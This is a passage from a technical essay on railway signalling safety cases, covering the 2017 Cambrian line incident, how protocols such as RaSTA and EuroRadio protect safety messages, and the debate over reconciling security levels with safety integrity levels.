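The rows differ in strength. Anyone can check the calculation in the second row by hand, while the third row rests mostly on argument.

Goal Structuring Notation, a common alternative, presents the same kind of reasoning in a diagram of goals and sub-goals. *Industrial-Strength Verification of Solid State Interlocking Programs* uses it where one signalling principle holds only if others do, and lists the wiring and installation conditions beside the argument that depends on them.

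### Cases that depend on other cases

EN 50129 distinguishes three kinds of safety case, so that engineers don't have to prove the safety of the same equipment again at every station. A generic product safety case covers a reusable item, such as an object controller, whatever its use. A generic application safety case covers a type of use, such as an interlocking built to one country's signalling rules. A specific application safety case covers a single installation. It has one portion for the design and another for the physical implementation, which includes manufacture, installation and testing.

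CRR requires a new safety case to address each application condition in the safety cases it relies on, either by showing that the condition is met or by adding it to its own list of conditions.

Suppose the product case sets a condition that no other software on the object controller may slow down its one-hour self-test. The generic application case is written without knowing what each railway will install, so it carries the condition forward. The specific application case must then show that this station runs no such software, or turn the condition into an instruction to the maintainers. If the condition gets lost and an added program stretches the test from an hour to a week, the calculated rate rises from 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is outside SIL 4, even though no part has broken.

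Conditions that the design cannot meet become rules for technicians and signallers, such as the rule for running trains over rusty track circuits.

### What a modification reopens

An accepted system does not have to be approved again each time a new edition of the standard appears. Under the 2026 edition, systems accepted before the old standard's withdrawal date do not necessarily have to comply, but modifications and extensions to them should comply as far as is reasonably practicable. The old and new parts of one system can therefore comply with different editions.

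CRR requires the safety case for a change to list every subsystem the change affects, including interfaces. In practice, this list determines how much of the earlier safety work has to be reopened. The project has to look for new hazards, repeat the technical analysis for the altered parts and whatever exchanges data with them, and check that the application conditions still hold. The independent assessor also has to review the work again. *Safety Assessment Report* (Johansen, 2019), an assessment of a Danish train control application by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, was the sixth version in a little over three years, and the 2015 version was itself an update of an earlier one.

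Reassessing the whole system after every change would be far too slow, so engineers usually argue that the old system was acceptable, that the change affects only certain parts, and that those parts are still safe. This is a reasonable approach, and the most natural way for a railway to justify adding a security function. It depends on someone having shown that the old system was safe, and on the actual system matching the engineers' understanding of it.

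### The Cambrian line, October 2017

RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) describes a case where neither was true. Since 2011 the Cambrian lines in Wales had used European train control, in which a computer called the radio block centre sends movement authorities and speed limits to a screen in the cab. Ansaldo STS supplied the equipment as a pilot for the British main line. In October 2017 seven temporary speed restrictions were in force, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. Signallers entered the restrictions through a separate subsystem called GEST, which passed them to the radio block centre.

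Shortly after 23:00 on 19 October, the radio block centre restarted because a train had requested track that was now part of another train's movement authority. A controlled restart was the software's fail-safe response to such conflicts and happened 10 to 12 times a year. The restart wiped the temporary restrictions from the radio block centre's memory. GEST should have sent them again, but the part of its program that did this had stopped, probably because of a corrupted database entry. RAIB could not be certain because staff overwrote the logs while trying to get the trains running.

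Before letting trains move, the signallers had to check that the GEST screen showed every restriction. It did, but it was still showing the restrictions from before the restart, with green flags marking them as applied, because the part of the program that had stopped also updated the screen. A button for resuming service should have stayed locked, but it unlocked.

Three trains ran over the line the next morning without their drivers reporting anything. At about 10:02 a fourth train went through a 30 km/h restriction near Barmouth at about 80 km/h, which would give anyone at the crossing little more than a third of the intended warning time. The driver reported that the cab display was wrong. Nobody was hurt, and normal working resumed at 15:50.

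The European specification required speed information of this kind to meet SIL 4, with a tolerable rate of 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour for each train, or about once in 57,000 years of running. Ansaldo STS had built GEST to SIL 2, for which the tolerable rates are 100 times higher. The signallers' check was supposed to make up the difference. In effect the design had two channels, one of them a signaller looking at a screen, and the check worked only if the screen got its information by a different route from the upload. This was not an explicit requirement. Engineers in France had written the software requirements, and RAIB thought the team in Spain that developed the program probably did not know that the two routes had to be separate.

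The safety justification's hazard log included the failure to display correct restrictions, which led to a requirement that the GEST screen always match the radio block centre. Validation test 27 checked this requirement, but not what would happen if part of the program stopped. Watchdogs monitored the communication links on either side of the failed part, but nothing monitored the part itself.

GEST also had no generic product safety case. Ansaldo STS instead based its argument on the differences between the Welsh version and one for a French high-speed line. The safety report stated that the French product met its requirements, but did not mention that its design was unfinished. The French project later moved its restrictions into permanent memory so that track maintenance staff would not have to confirm them after each restart. This incidentally removed the weakness, but nobody made the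 same change in Wales. Ansaldo STS told RAIB that it had not thought the change necessary because the signallers checked the screen.

### Paperwork, and the assessor's reply

People often complain that safety cases turn into paperwork, and the Cambrian project supports that complaint. The hazard log entry was linked to a requirement, and the requirement had a test. Network Rail, which owns the line, had countersigned the safety report. An auditor would have found a document at each step, yet if one piece of software stopped, both the upload and the check on it could fail.

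The form of a safety case makes this easier to miss. CRR wants every heading to appear, with an explanation where one does not apply, and accepts references in place of the documents themselves. It suggests that applicants review their own case against its checklist. These rules are sensible for a regulator that has to navigate thousands of pages, but they encourage completeness, and a complete case can still be wrong.

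A safety case can satisfy its own requirements even when those requirements are inadequate. The usual safeguard is independent safety assessment. CENELEC's draft defines independence as freedom from involvement in the same intellectual, commercial or management entity. The assessor decides whether the system meets its safety requirements and also judges whether it is fit for its purpose. The second judgement is meant to catch inadequate requirements.

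On the Cambrian project, the assessor, Lloyd's Register Rail, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no report of a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST. Ansaldo STS answered that GEST had no product safety case because the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for one, and sent SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the observation before the French line had opened with its final design. RAIB thought Network Rail's review panel might have asked for further assurance if Lloyd's Register Rail had pressed for more or left the observation open.

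I think the problem was the assessor's scope rather than its independence, since nothing in RAIB's account suggests that the assessor was too close to the supplier. Network Rail had not asked the assessor to examine the GEST requirements critically, and probably lacked the experience at the time to do so itself. Each organisation could reasonably have assumed that another had examined them.

The assessor's successor, Ricardo, told RAIB that it now checks more systematically that projects have identified foreseeable hazards, recorded the assumptions on which safety depends, and produced evidence for every safety requirement. In Wales, the check on assumptions would have been the useful one. RAIB also reminded assessors to find out what an earlier review covered before relying on its conclusions.

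After the incident, Network Rail had staff enter the speed restrictions by hand after each restart and run a test train to confirm them. It later replaced this with a second, manual restart and an independent check of the data log. RAIB still recommended a technical solution that met SIL 4 without relying on such procedures. Britain's rail regulator told RAIB in a letter, *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (Stewart, 2024), that it had closed that recommendation, more than six years after the trains ran without their speed limits.

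## How safety messages survive an untrusted network

The speed restrictions on the Cambrian line were lost between two computers, and trains ran without them. Modern interlockings constantly exchange safety messages with other computers. *A Security Architecture for Railway Signalling* (Schlehuber, Heinrich and colleagues, 2020) describes the arrangement at Deutsche Bahn (DB), the German railway, where the interlocking sits in a protected building and sends its orders over a data network to object controllers along the track. Railways want to build such networks from standard commercial parts, which cost less than proprietary equipment.

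Nobody could show that every switch and router on an untrusted network fails safely. Engineers therefore treat the network as a black channel, which means they assume it can lose, alter or delay messages or insert false ones, and they put all the protection into the safety-related equipment at its two ends. The safety case then needs evidence about that equipment, and a technician can replace a switch without reopening the case.

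The European standard for this approach is EN 50159. *EuroRadio FIS* (2023), published by the signalling supplier group UNISIG, takes its architecture from that standard. It specifies EuroRadio, the protocol that protects radio messages in the European Train Control System (ETCS). The specification places a safety layer between the train control application and the communication system at each end, and it does not define the network between the two ends.

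The equipment at each end can only reject wrong messages and go to a safe state when the right ones stop arriving, because it cannot make the network deliver them. If the network lost every message, the system would be safe but unusable.

### Seven threats and their defences

EN 50159 lists seven things that can go wrong with a message. *SIST EN 50159-2:2002* (2002), the Slovenian edition of an earlier version, already contained a matrix of threats and defences. The table applies the same idea to an interlocking's order to move a set of points to the left.

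| Threat | What happens to the order | Main defences |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | An old "move left" arrives again after the points have moved back | Sequence number, time stamp |
| Deletion | The order never arrives | Sequence number, time-out |
| Insertion | An order for another set of points arrives here | Sequence number, sender and receiver identifiers |
| Re-sequencing | "Move left" and a later "move right" arrive in the wrong order | Sequence number, time stamp |
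| Corruption | "Left" turns into "right" on the way | Safety code |
| Delay | The order arrives long after the interlocking sent it | Time stamp, time-out |
| Masquerade | A false order arrives that seems to come from the interlocking | Cryptographic authentication |

No single defence covers the whole list. Sequence numbers do not reveal delay, because ten messages can all arrive a minute late and still be in order. They reveal a lost message only when the next one arrives, so detecting a silent link also requires a time-out.

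### Three categories of network

The defences a network needs depend partly on who could access it, and EN 50159 sorts networks into three categories on that basis. In category 1, the designer knows every connected device and the network's properties stay fixed, as with a cable between two cabinets in a locked room. In category 2, some of the network is unknown or may change, but the designer can rule out unauthorised access. A railway's private network that also carries other traffic might qualify. In category 3, the designer cannot rule out unauthorised access, as with radio or a public network.

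The safety case for a category 1 or 2 network may treat masquerade as negligible, so messages need cryptography only on a category 3 network. UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023) puts the data links between trains and trackside in category 3, calling them open transmission systems.

The choice between categories 2 and 3 depends on an assumption about who can access the network, and that assumption can become false without any change to the signalling. If a maintenance team connects a modem to a private network, the messages on it may need a defence that the designers left out. Physical access raises the same problem because, as Schlehuber and colleagues point out, a railway cannot fence off its equipment as a factory can, and signals and points lie unprotected along the track. A railway that claims category 2 for a cable running through hundreds of trackside cabinets has to explain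 why unauthorised people could not open one.

### One order, from interlocking to points

DB typically uses a protocol called RaSTA (Rail Safe Transport Application) for these links. Heinrich's lecture slides, *RaSTA im Safety und Security Kontext* (2021), show the layout of a message. The first 28 bytes hold the length, the message type, the receiver and sender identifiers, two sequence numbers and two time stamps. The order itself comes next, followed by the safety code.

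Suppose the interlocking orders points 17 to move left. It gives the message the next sequence number, 5202, and adds the current time. It also copies in the last sequence number and time stamp it received from the object controller. It then calculates the safety code from the message and attaches it. According to Schlehuber and colleagues, RaSTA carries signalling messages over at least two separate channels, so the loss of one cable need not stop the order.

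The object controller has several checks to make before it starts the motor:

1. **Safety code.** The controller recalculates the code from the message and compares the result with the code it received. If they differ, it discards the message, and the points stay where they are. This check comes first because damage could have affected any field, including the sequence number. EuroRadio normally follows the same order, UNISIG specifies, and uses the contents of a message only once its code has proved correct.
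2. **Identifiers.** If the message is for a different controller, or comes from an unknown sender, the controller discards it.
3. **Sequence number.** The controller expects 5202. If it has already accepted 5202, this is a repeat, perhaps the copy from the second channel, and it ignores it. If 5203 arrives first, something is missing, and the controller asks the interlocking to send the missing message again.
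4. **Age.** The controller compares the copied time stamp with its own clock. If its own last message left at 10:00:00.0 and the order containing that time arrives at 10:00:00.4, the order is at most 0.4 seconds old, because the interlocking can only have sent it after receiving the controller's message. The two clocks do not have to agree. If the order is too old, the controller does not act on it.

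When there are no orders to send, the interlocking and the controller exchange regular heartbeat messages. If nothing valid arrives within a set time, the controller goes to its safe state, as SSI's controllers do, and the points stay where they are. The interlocking also stops receiving reports from the points, so it keeps the signals that protect them at stop.

The time-out matters most when the interlocking withdraws a permission. If a signal is showing proceed and the order to return it to stop gets lost, the controller has no message to check, and only the time-out turns the signal red. The length of the time-out therefore determines how long a wrong proceed signal can last, and it belongs in the detection and negation times that the safety case has to justify.

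That limit is hard to get right. In *Formal analysis of timeliness in the RaSTA protocol*, Naumann, Jakobs and Werner studied whether RaSTA prevents messages from becoming obsolete before the application uses them. They found a counterexample to a proposed time bound and derived a better one that held under the same assumptions. An error like this in a time bound would be a systematic fault.

### Why a safety code stops noise but not a forger

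A safety code of b bits can take 2ᵇ different values. If random damage scrambles a message, the code the receiver calculates is unrelated to the code that arrived, so the two match by chance about once in 2ᵇ times. An 8-bit code therefore fails to detect about one scrambled message in 256.

Designers can use this to choose the length. If an interlocking sends an object controller ten messages a second, it sends 36,000 an hour. In the worst case for a black channel, the network damages every one.

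| Check bits | Share of random damage missed | Damaged messages accepted per hour | Forged messages accepted if the forger knows the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.55 | All |
| 32 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8.4 × 10⁻⁶ | All |
| 64 | 5.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 2.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ | All |

If the controller is allowed 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, a 32-bit code is too short. Even if the network damaged only one message in 1,000, the rate would be 8.4 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. A 64-bit code uses less than a millionth of the allowance.

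Some message errors follow a pattern rather than occurring at random. A faulty memory chip, for example, may flip the same bit in every message, so designers also look for codes that are certain to catch the most common patterns. The draft *prEN 50159* has separate guidance on choosing a safety code and on its length.

The last column of the table does not depend on the number of bits. The receiver accepts any message whose code matches its contents, and the method for calculating the code is in a published standard, so someone who writes a false "move right" order can calculate the correct code for it just as the interlocking would. They can also give an old message a new sequence number and a fresh time stamp, then recalculate its code.

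A message authentication code (MAC) protects against forged messages. The sender calculates it from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the calculation with the same key. A forger who knows the algorithm but not the key has to guess, and each guess at a 64-bit code has about a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of being right. At ten guesses a second, success would take about 29 billion years on average. This estimate holds only if the algorithm is strong and the key stays secret, so that no method works better than guessing.

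A good keyed code also catches random damage at the same rate as an ordinary safety code of the same length, so it can detect both random damage and deliberate tampering. It takes more work to run because, unlike an ordinary code, it relies on secret keys that someone has to create, deliver to every controller, protect there and eventually replace.

### RaSTA and a key for its safety code

RaSTA calculates its safety code with MD4, a hash function from around 1990 that turns a message into a 128-bit fingerprint. Cryptographers abandoned MD4 long ago because they can construct two messages with the same fingerprint. This weakness hardly matters for detecting random damage. The lack of a secret key is a bigger problem, because it lets a forger calculate a valid safety code for a false message. Switching to a modern hash function such as SHA-2 without adding a key would not prevent this.

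Heinrich tests RaSTA against the Dolev-Yao attacker, a standard model in security research. This attacker can read, intercept, change and insert any message but cannot break sound cryptography. Heinrich considers reading harmless because the position of a set of points is not secret, and RaSTA already copes with lost messages. Changing or inserting messages is dangerous because it could make a signal show proceed instead of stop, move points right instead of left, or make an occupied track appear clear.

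Heinrich proposes replacing MD4 with a keyed hash function and suggests BLAKE2b or SipHash. The message layout could stay much the same, but the RaSTA standard would need an extension, and every object controller would need secure storage and a safe way to receive its keys. Heinrich's doctoral thesis, *Security Engineering in Safety-critical Railway Signalling* (2021), likewise extends a safe transport protocol with cryptographic authentication.

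The alternative is to leave RaSTA unchanged and send its messages through an encrypted tunnel. DB's architecture does this with a separate security box next to each object controller. In the slides, Heinrich asks whether RaSTA should provide security at all, and lists three concerns: how often security software needs updates, what that means for safety approval, and freedom from interference. A keyed hash inside RaSTA would make the cryptography part of the approved safety software, so fixing a newly discovered weakness in it would mean changing that software.

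The tunnel's protection ends at the box, so messages travel the last stretch to the controller with only the MD4 code. Schlehuber and colleagues want that stretch to be as short as possible, for example by putting both functions on one circuit board.

The urgency of this problem depends on how easily an attacker could reach and exploit the network. Schlehuber and colleagues rate impersonation of an interlocking or object controller as the most severe attack, because people could die. *Tagungsband SRSS 2023* (2023), the proceedings of a German signalling symposium, includes a paper on practical attacks on RaSTA, so researchers no longer treat the problem as purely theoretical.

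### EuroRadio and its ageing cipher

EuroRadio has used a keyed code from the start, because ETCS sends movement authorities by radio and anyone nearby can transmit. When a train connects to a radio block centre, each side sends the other a 64-bit random number. Each side then combines the two numbers with a long-term secret key they already share to calculate the same set of session keys. They prove to each other that they have these keys before exchanging any train data. If the procedure takes longer than 40 seconds, the train's equipment stops the attempt and reports the failure.

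Every data message carries a 64-bit message authentication code (MAC). The sender puts the receiver's identity in front of the message to calculate the code, then removes it before sending. The receiver adds its own identity when it checks the code, so a message meant for another train fails the check. A direction flag shows which side sent the message, so a train can reject its own messages if someone sends them back to it.

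The response to a failed check depends on what the failure suggests:

- If the MAC of a data message is wrong, the receiver discards the message and may report the error, but the connection stays open. Radio interference could easily have caused it.
- If the MAC is correct but the direction flag is wrong, the receiver closes the connection. Interference could hardly produce that combination.
- If a MAC is wrong while the two sides are connecting, there is no connection.

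Two of the six message types carry no MAC. One is the first message, sent before the two sides have session keys. The other is the disconnect request, which UNISIG leaves unprotected on the grounds that a disconnection affects only availability. This is ordinary fail-safe reasoning, but it also means that someone could stop a train with a forged message.

EuroRadio's safety layer deals with corruption, insertion and masquerade, but an annex to the specification leaves delay, re-sequencing, deletion and replay to the train control application. New session keys make messages from an earlier connection useless, but within one connection the application has to reject repeats. *TRAKS* (Thomas et al., 2018), a proposal for managing railway keys, confirms that the application layer has checks against replay. For links between neighbouring radio block centres, UNISIG's *SUBSET-098* (2023) adds a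 layer between EuroRadio and the application. A safety case would therefore be wrong to cite EuroRadio alone as its defence against all seven threats.

EuroRadio's weakness is its MAC algorithm, which uses DES, a cipher that the US government published in 1977, with keys of only 56 effective bits. *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to forge messages between trains and trackside. The attack works only by combining weaknesses in the railway's radio encryption, in EuroRadio and in the train control application.

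The EuroRadio part of the attack relies on collisions, where two different messages have the same code under the same key. A collision can reveal information about the key. Guessing a 64-bit code takes around 2⁶³ attempts, but someone who collects messages can expect a collision after roughly 2³², or about 4 billion, because each new message could match any earlier one. EuroRadio's session keys make this much harder. A connection carrying one message a second for a whole day would produce 86,400 codes, and the chance of a collision among them is about 2 in 10 billion. The attack is therefore more practical for someone who can record many trains for a long time. The finding is still serious because trains and radio equipment stay in service for decades and the cipher will only get weaker.

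The 2023 edition of UNISIG's EuroRadio specification, published six years after the attack, still accepts only the DES-based MAC. UNISIG's end-to-end security specification instead adds Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that also protects web traffic, between the safety layer and the network. Both sides must prove their identity with digital certificates, and TLS protects every message against alteration. Encryption is optional, which fits Heinrich's view that reading the messages does little harm. A TLS failure must block all communication.

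The *Secure Communication Specification*, released in March 2026 by EU-Rail, the European Union's rail research partnership, requires TLS 1.3, while UNISIG also allows the older TLS 1.2. For messages that need no secrecy, it specifies a keyed code based on the hash function SHA-384. The possible uses it lists include train protection and the standard interfaces between interlockings and trackside equipment. EU-Rail also plans to add ciphers that could withstand quantum computers. EU-Rail's *Migration Guideline* (2026) refers to UNISIG's 2023 specification as the TLS layer for ETCS.

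These protections do not automatically extend to existing lines. UNISIG's TLS layer does not apply to ETCS over GPRS, the packet data service of the railways' current radio system, where the older EuroRadio arrangement still applies. Trains there still depend on the 64-bit DES code that the 2017 attack targeted, and on whatever protection the radio network provides. On newer links that use TLS, the safety layer still checks every message with that code, because TLS counts as part of the black channel in the safety case.

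## Why a deliberate attacker upsets the safety case

Of the seven threats to a message, only masquerade requires intent. Noise, broken cables and slow switches can cause the other six. Most of a signalling safety case also deals with accidental causes, because engineers developed its methods for equipment that breaks and people who make mistakes. According to *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), railway safety engineering assumes that failures are random, independent and statistically bounded, so engineers can put a limit on how often they happen. It also assumes a benign environment, in which heat or electrical noise may disturb the equipment but nobody does so deliberately.

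### How an attacker breaks each assumption

Random faults occur regardless of where the trains are, so even dangerous faults usually do no harm. An attacker can choose the moment. In 2008 someone in the Polish city of Łódź reportedly used a modified remote control to move tram points, and a tram derailed. The points responded to infrared commands without any check on who had sent them. No component had failed, so the risk would not have shown up in a table of failure rates.

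Two channels protect against a fault only if they fail independently, and an attacker can make them fail together. Athar and colleagues point out that railways often depend on a few suppliers, with remote access and shared update mechanisms. If an attacker corrupts a supplier's software, the normal update process could install the same malicious change in both channels at every station that takes the update. The channels' outputs would then match, so the comparator would not detect the change.

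Past failure rates also no longer predict future ones when someone attacks a system deliberately. In *The Notion of Security Risk*, the safety researcher Peter Ladkin gives the example of an electrical protection device that malfunctions about once a year. An intruder reprograms it to malfunction, staff reset it, and the next day the intruder does it again. The hazard now occurs daily, 365 times as often as the safety analysis allowed, although the device is no less reliable than before. Hiroshima University's *Evaluating systems that keep running under attack* describes attacks as arriving in correlated bursts, and finds that a model with a constant random rate misjudges the risk.

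The assumption of benign surroundings failed in Poland in August 2023, when people halted trains without having to break into a computer. They transmitted a radio-stop command that the railway's radios accepted from any sender. The trains stopped safely, which is what the command is for. Designers of fail-safe equipment treat an unnecessary stop as a nuisance, but here it was the purpose of the attack. Netkachova and Bloomfield observe in *Security Informed Safety* that designing systems to stop when something goes wrong makes it relatively easy to deny people the service.

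### What security changes, claim by claim

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, checked which claims in an outline safety case would still hold if someone attacked the system. Their example was a simple device, such as a smart sensor or a medical infusion pump, so their results apply to signalling only by analogy. They started from the view that the hazards stay the same. A signal wrongly showing proceed is equally dangerous whether a technician or an intruder caused it. However, the possibility of an attack changes the judgement of how likely the hazard is to lead to an accident.

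| Claim in the safety case | Effect of security | What engineers have to add |
|---|---|---|
| The device is configured correctly | Stands | More independent checks, tighter control of configuration tools |
| Users have the right training | Stands | Security awareness |
| The evaluated device is adequate | Stands | Changes to the claims beneath it |
| The supplied device is equivalent to the evaluated one | Stands | Closer scrutiny of the supply chain |
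| The device will stay adequate | Widens | Malicious events, and attackers who improve |
| The device has its safety properties | Widens | Security functions, and proof that they do not conflict with safety |
| Engineers have dealt with vulnerabilities and hazards | Widens | Threats during development as well as in the product |
| The design reduces risks in use | Widens | Changes to how people operate the device, and security controls |
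| Confidential information stays confidential | New | A separate argument |
| The device does not help attacks on itself or others | New | A separate argument |
| Staff or equipment detect malicious events and respond | New | Preventive and reactive measures |

The claim about the future probably causes the most trouble for railways. Braband (2016) notes in *What's Security Level got to do with Safety Integrity Level?* that signalling contracts usually require support for at least 25 years, and that many relay interlockings last much longer. Published research can reduce a cipher's resistance to forgery, but not a vital relay's resistance to a broken wire. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that stronger attackers may force suppliers to reconsider how long equipment can stay in service.

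Widening the claim about vulnerabilities also affects evidence that seemed settled. Safety standards already require engineers to justify trusting their software tools. To account for attackers, engineers must also consider that a tool might have been made to insert malicious code or omit findings from its reports.

On a railway, the new confidentiality claim matters less for network messages than for project documents and details of the engineers' tools, which could help someone prepare an attack.

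This paper exercise on a skeleton safety case shows where an existing case needs work, but it does not demonstrate that a revised case would convince an assessor. Its general conclusion has nevertheless become official British advice. NPSA's *Security-informed safety* calls a safety case "incomplete and unconvincing" if it does not consider security.

### Adelard's assessments of British train control

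The consultancy Adelard, where Bloomfield and Stroud worked, has applied this thinking to real railway equipment. *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective* (Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues, 2016) describes three pieces of work on the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which consists of ETCS and its radio network.

Adelard began around 2011 with the specifications. The team examined what the equipment on a train relies on, considered what would happen if that reliance were misplaced, and developed seven attack scenarios. They graded each one by criteria such as the access and skill it needed and how far its effects would spread. In general, remote attacks needed less sophistication and could affect more trains than attacks that needed local access, but they were easier to prevent.

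They then assessed the risk of a national ERTMS network for the government. Their fault trees, diagrams that trace an unwanted event back to its possible causes, covered both unsafe train movements and trains that could not move at all. They rated attackers from A, people using other people's scripts, to E, experts who can build new tools and large test beds and influence insiders. Usually only states have level E capabilities.

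An attacker might need only capability B to change the data that configure SIL 4 equipment. This is the level of someone with physical access, such as an engineer who can plug in a maintenance console. Bloomfield and colleagues say this estimate may be too pessimistic because they worked from a generic design. They also found that treating the network as untrusted and protecting its endpoints raised the capability needed for a fatal network attack from between C and E to between D and E, which supports the black channel approach.

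In the worst case, an attack could cause an accident with 100 or more deaths. The team expected a physical attack to disrupt part of the network for about a week. If investigators traced an accident to a weakness in the signalling computers, the railway would have to check every device of the same type, which could cause nationwide disruption for several weeks.

The third piece of work examined each major supplier's onboard ETCS equipment. Adelard held hazard and operability (Hazop) workshops, where experts use a list of prompts to ask what could go wrong at each point in a design. Testers from the security company MWR InfoSecurity then tried attacks at the suppliers' test sites. The train owners wrote the resulting recommendations into their contracts.

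Adelard has not published those recommendations, because they would reveal weaknesses. Outsiders can therefore judge the methods but not how serious the problems were or whether the suppliers fixed them. The published account also contains no attack probabilities. Adelard left it to government agencies to judge how likely a particular group was to attack.

### The dispute over probabilities

An object controller limited to 5 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour is allowed to fail dangerously about once in 23,000 years. To count attacks towards that limit, the supplier would have to estimate how often someone will successfully attack the controller.

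Ladkin argues that engineers cannot do this, because the answer depends on people's motives. Somebody might, for instance, attack a system after quarrelling with a lover. Ladkin suggests grading a vulnerability by how few barriers remain:

1. Nobody knows about it.
2. Someone knows about it, but no method of exploiting it exists.
3. A method exists.
4. There is also a way to get that method into this particular system.
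5. The malicious code is in place and only has to run.

Ladkin combines the level with the severity of the hazard. Engineers can often establish the level by investigation, unlike an attacker's motive. But the scale does not predict how soon a vulnerability will move from level 2 to level 3, and nobody can observe a vulnerability at level 1.

Jens Braband, a signalling engineer at Siemens, reaches a similar conclusion from the perspective of safety approval. In *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016), Braband examines a formula from a 2015 draft of part of IEC 62443, the standards series on security for industrial control systems. The series grades protection in security levels (SLs) from 1 to 4, and the formula was an example of how to choose one. Engineers rated likelihood from 1 ("remote") to 5 ("certain") and impact from 1 ("trivial") to 5 ("critical"), and multiplied the two to get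 a risk, R. The required level was then:

SL = the smaller of 4 and (R/4 − 1/4), rounded down

An attack with a critical impact and a remote likelihood scores 5 × 1 = 5, which gives SL 1. An attack with a trivial impact that is certain to happen also scores 5 and gets SL 1. The formula would therefore lead to the same basic protection against a possible train collision as against a daily nuisance. Scores of 8 and 9 give SL 1 and SL 2 respectively, although the ratings are too rough to justify so fine a distinction.

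Braband's main objection is that the ratings are only ranks. Rating "minor" as 2 and "major" as 4 does not make "major" twice as bad, and nobody would think of multiplying the ratings if they were letters. Braband calls the approach "pseudo-quantification" and considers it dangerous because its users need not think about the attacks themselves. The paper's alternative keeps the table of likelihood and impact but drops the arithmetic. Engineers assume SL 1 protection, look for scenarios that remain unacceptable, strengthen the protections that would help, and check every scenario again.

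The argument for using probabilities is that a railway with a limited budget may have to choose between better locks on trackside cabinets, new radios and a safer level crossing, and needs a common scale to compare them. Choudhary, of the engineering firm Arup, considers quantitative methods and cost-benefit analysis for railway cyber threats that have no historical data.

*Cyber LOPA* (2020) includes attack probabilities in the calculation that sets a safety function's safety integrity level (SIL). When those probabilities were small, changing one by 0.001 changed the required risk reduction by about 15%, which would usually leave the SIL unchanged. The paper says the method works only if the estimates are accurate to about 0.001. Nobody has shown that they can estimate an attacker's chance of success that accurately, and the paper acknowledges that attacks lack the statistical data available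 for physical failures.

Recent railway models have the same difficulty. *Dynamic Causal Attack Graph based Cyber-security Risk Assessment Framework for CTCS System* (2025), on Chinese train control, gives malware a 0.001 probability of spreading in the central equipment and a 0.00001 probability in the trackside equipment. *Bayesian and Multi-Objective Decision Support for Incident Mitigation in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) models a hypothetical attack on a metro, halves each weakness's exposure probability to get the chance of a successful attack, and leaves comparison with expert opinion to future work. Such numbers may help designers compare two layouts within one model, but they cannot support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour.

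Netkachova and Bloomfield do use probabilities, in repeated simulations of infrastructure under attack, but insist that modellers justify the attacker's assumed capability and frequency. Popov's *Stochastic modeling of safety and security of the e-Motor, an ASIL-D device* offers a more practical compromise for new devices. Engineers first use ordinary hazard analysis to find how an attack could affect safety, and treat its likelihood as a separate question. A signalling supplier could then work out what happens if an attacker controls one of two channels, without guessing how often attacks will occur.

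### Why a SIL does not convert into a security level

Both scales run from 1 to 4, which invites people to equate them. But a SIL is "a reliability requirement on a safety function", as Ladkin (2016), in *Rethinking Safety and Security/11 PCB Layout Myths*, puts it. An SL describes an attacker:

| Level | SIL: tolerable dangerous failures per hour | SL: what the protection must withstand |
|---|---|---|
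| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Casual or accidental violation |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | Deliberate attack with simple means, few resources and general skills |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | Sophisticated attack with moderate resources and knowledge of control systems |
| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | Sophisticated attack with extended resources and high motivation |

Each higher security level (SL) requires a system to withstand a more capable attacker. No fixed ratio relates this scale to safety integrity levels (SILs), where each step up cuts the permitted failure rate to a tenth.

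IEC 62443 groups its requirements into seven categories: authentication, control of use, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events, and availability of resources. Engineers can set a different security level (SL) for each. An interlocking, for example, may need strong authentication but little confidentiality, and a single safety integrity level (SIL) cannot represent that difference.

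RaSTA's unkeyed safety code shows the mismatch in practice, since it can meet a strict target for random damage and still accept forgeries.

DIN's *Electric signalling systems for railways* (2015), the German guideline DIN VDE V 0831-104, therefore derives the SL without using the SIL. Its tables rate the attacker's means, resources and knowledge, and a rule combines the ratings. Other tables cover where the attack takes place, how easily investigators could trace it, and how much damage it could do. Two SIL 4 computers might need different SLs if one is in a guarded building and the other in a trackside cabinet. EULYNX, EUG, RCA and OCORA's *Security Guideline* (2023), from a group of European signalling initiatives, also rates attackers by knowledge and resources.

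The scales overlap at SL 1, which covers casual and accidental misuse, which safety engineers have always had to consider. DIN has an annex that relates the SL 1 requirements to functional safety, and Braband argues that a safety-related system should have SL 1 protection in any case. Otherwise the scales are better kept apart, and *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (2017) proposes a framework meant to separate security requirements from safety requirements.

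The 2025 draft of IEC 63452, the international railway cybersecurity standard due for publication in February 2027, covers the relationship between safety integrity levels (SILs) and security levels (SLs) in an annex that also has a heading on quantifying security. The annex gives guidance but sets no requirements. Another annex gives four examples of how to accept risks, all of which include a likelihood assessment. Even engineers who reject attack probabilities have to decide which attackers are worth defending against, and that is partly a judgement of likelihood.

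### Attacks that look like ordinary faults

Signalling engineers can fairly reply that fail-safe design already covers many attacks. Jamming a radio link can have the same effect as a thunderstorm, and cutting a cable the same effect as careless digging. The object controller's time-out works in each case. An intruder who controls one channel of a two-out-of-two system causes the same kind of mismatch at the comparator as a faulty processor. If the hazards are the same and the design already handles their causes, the engineers do not need to start again.

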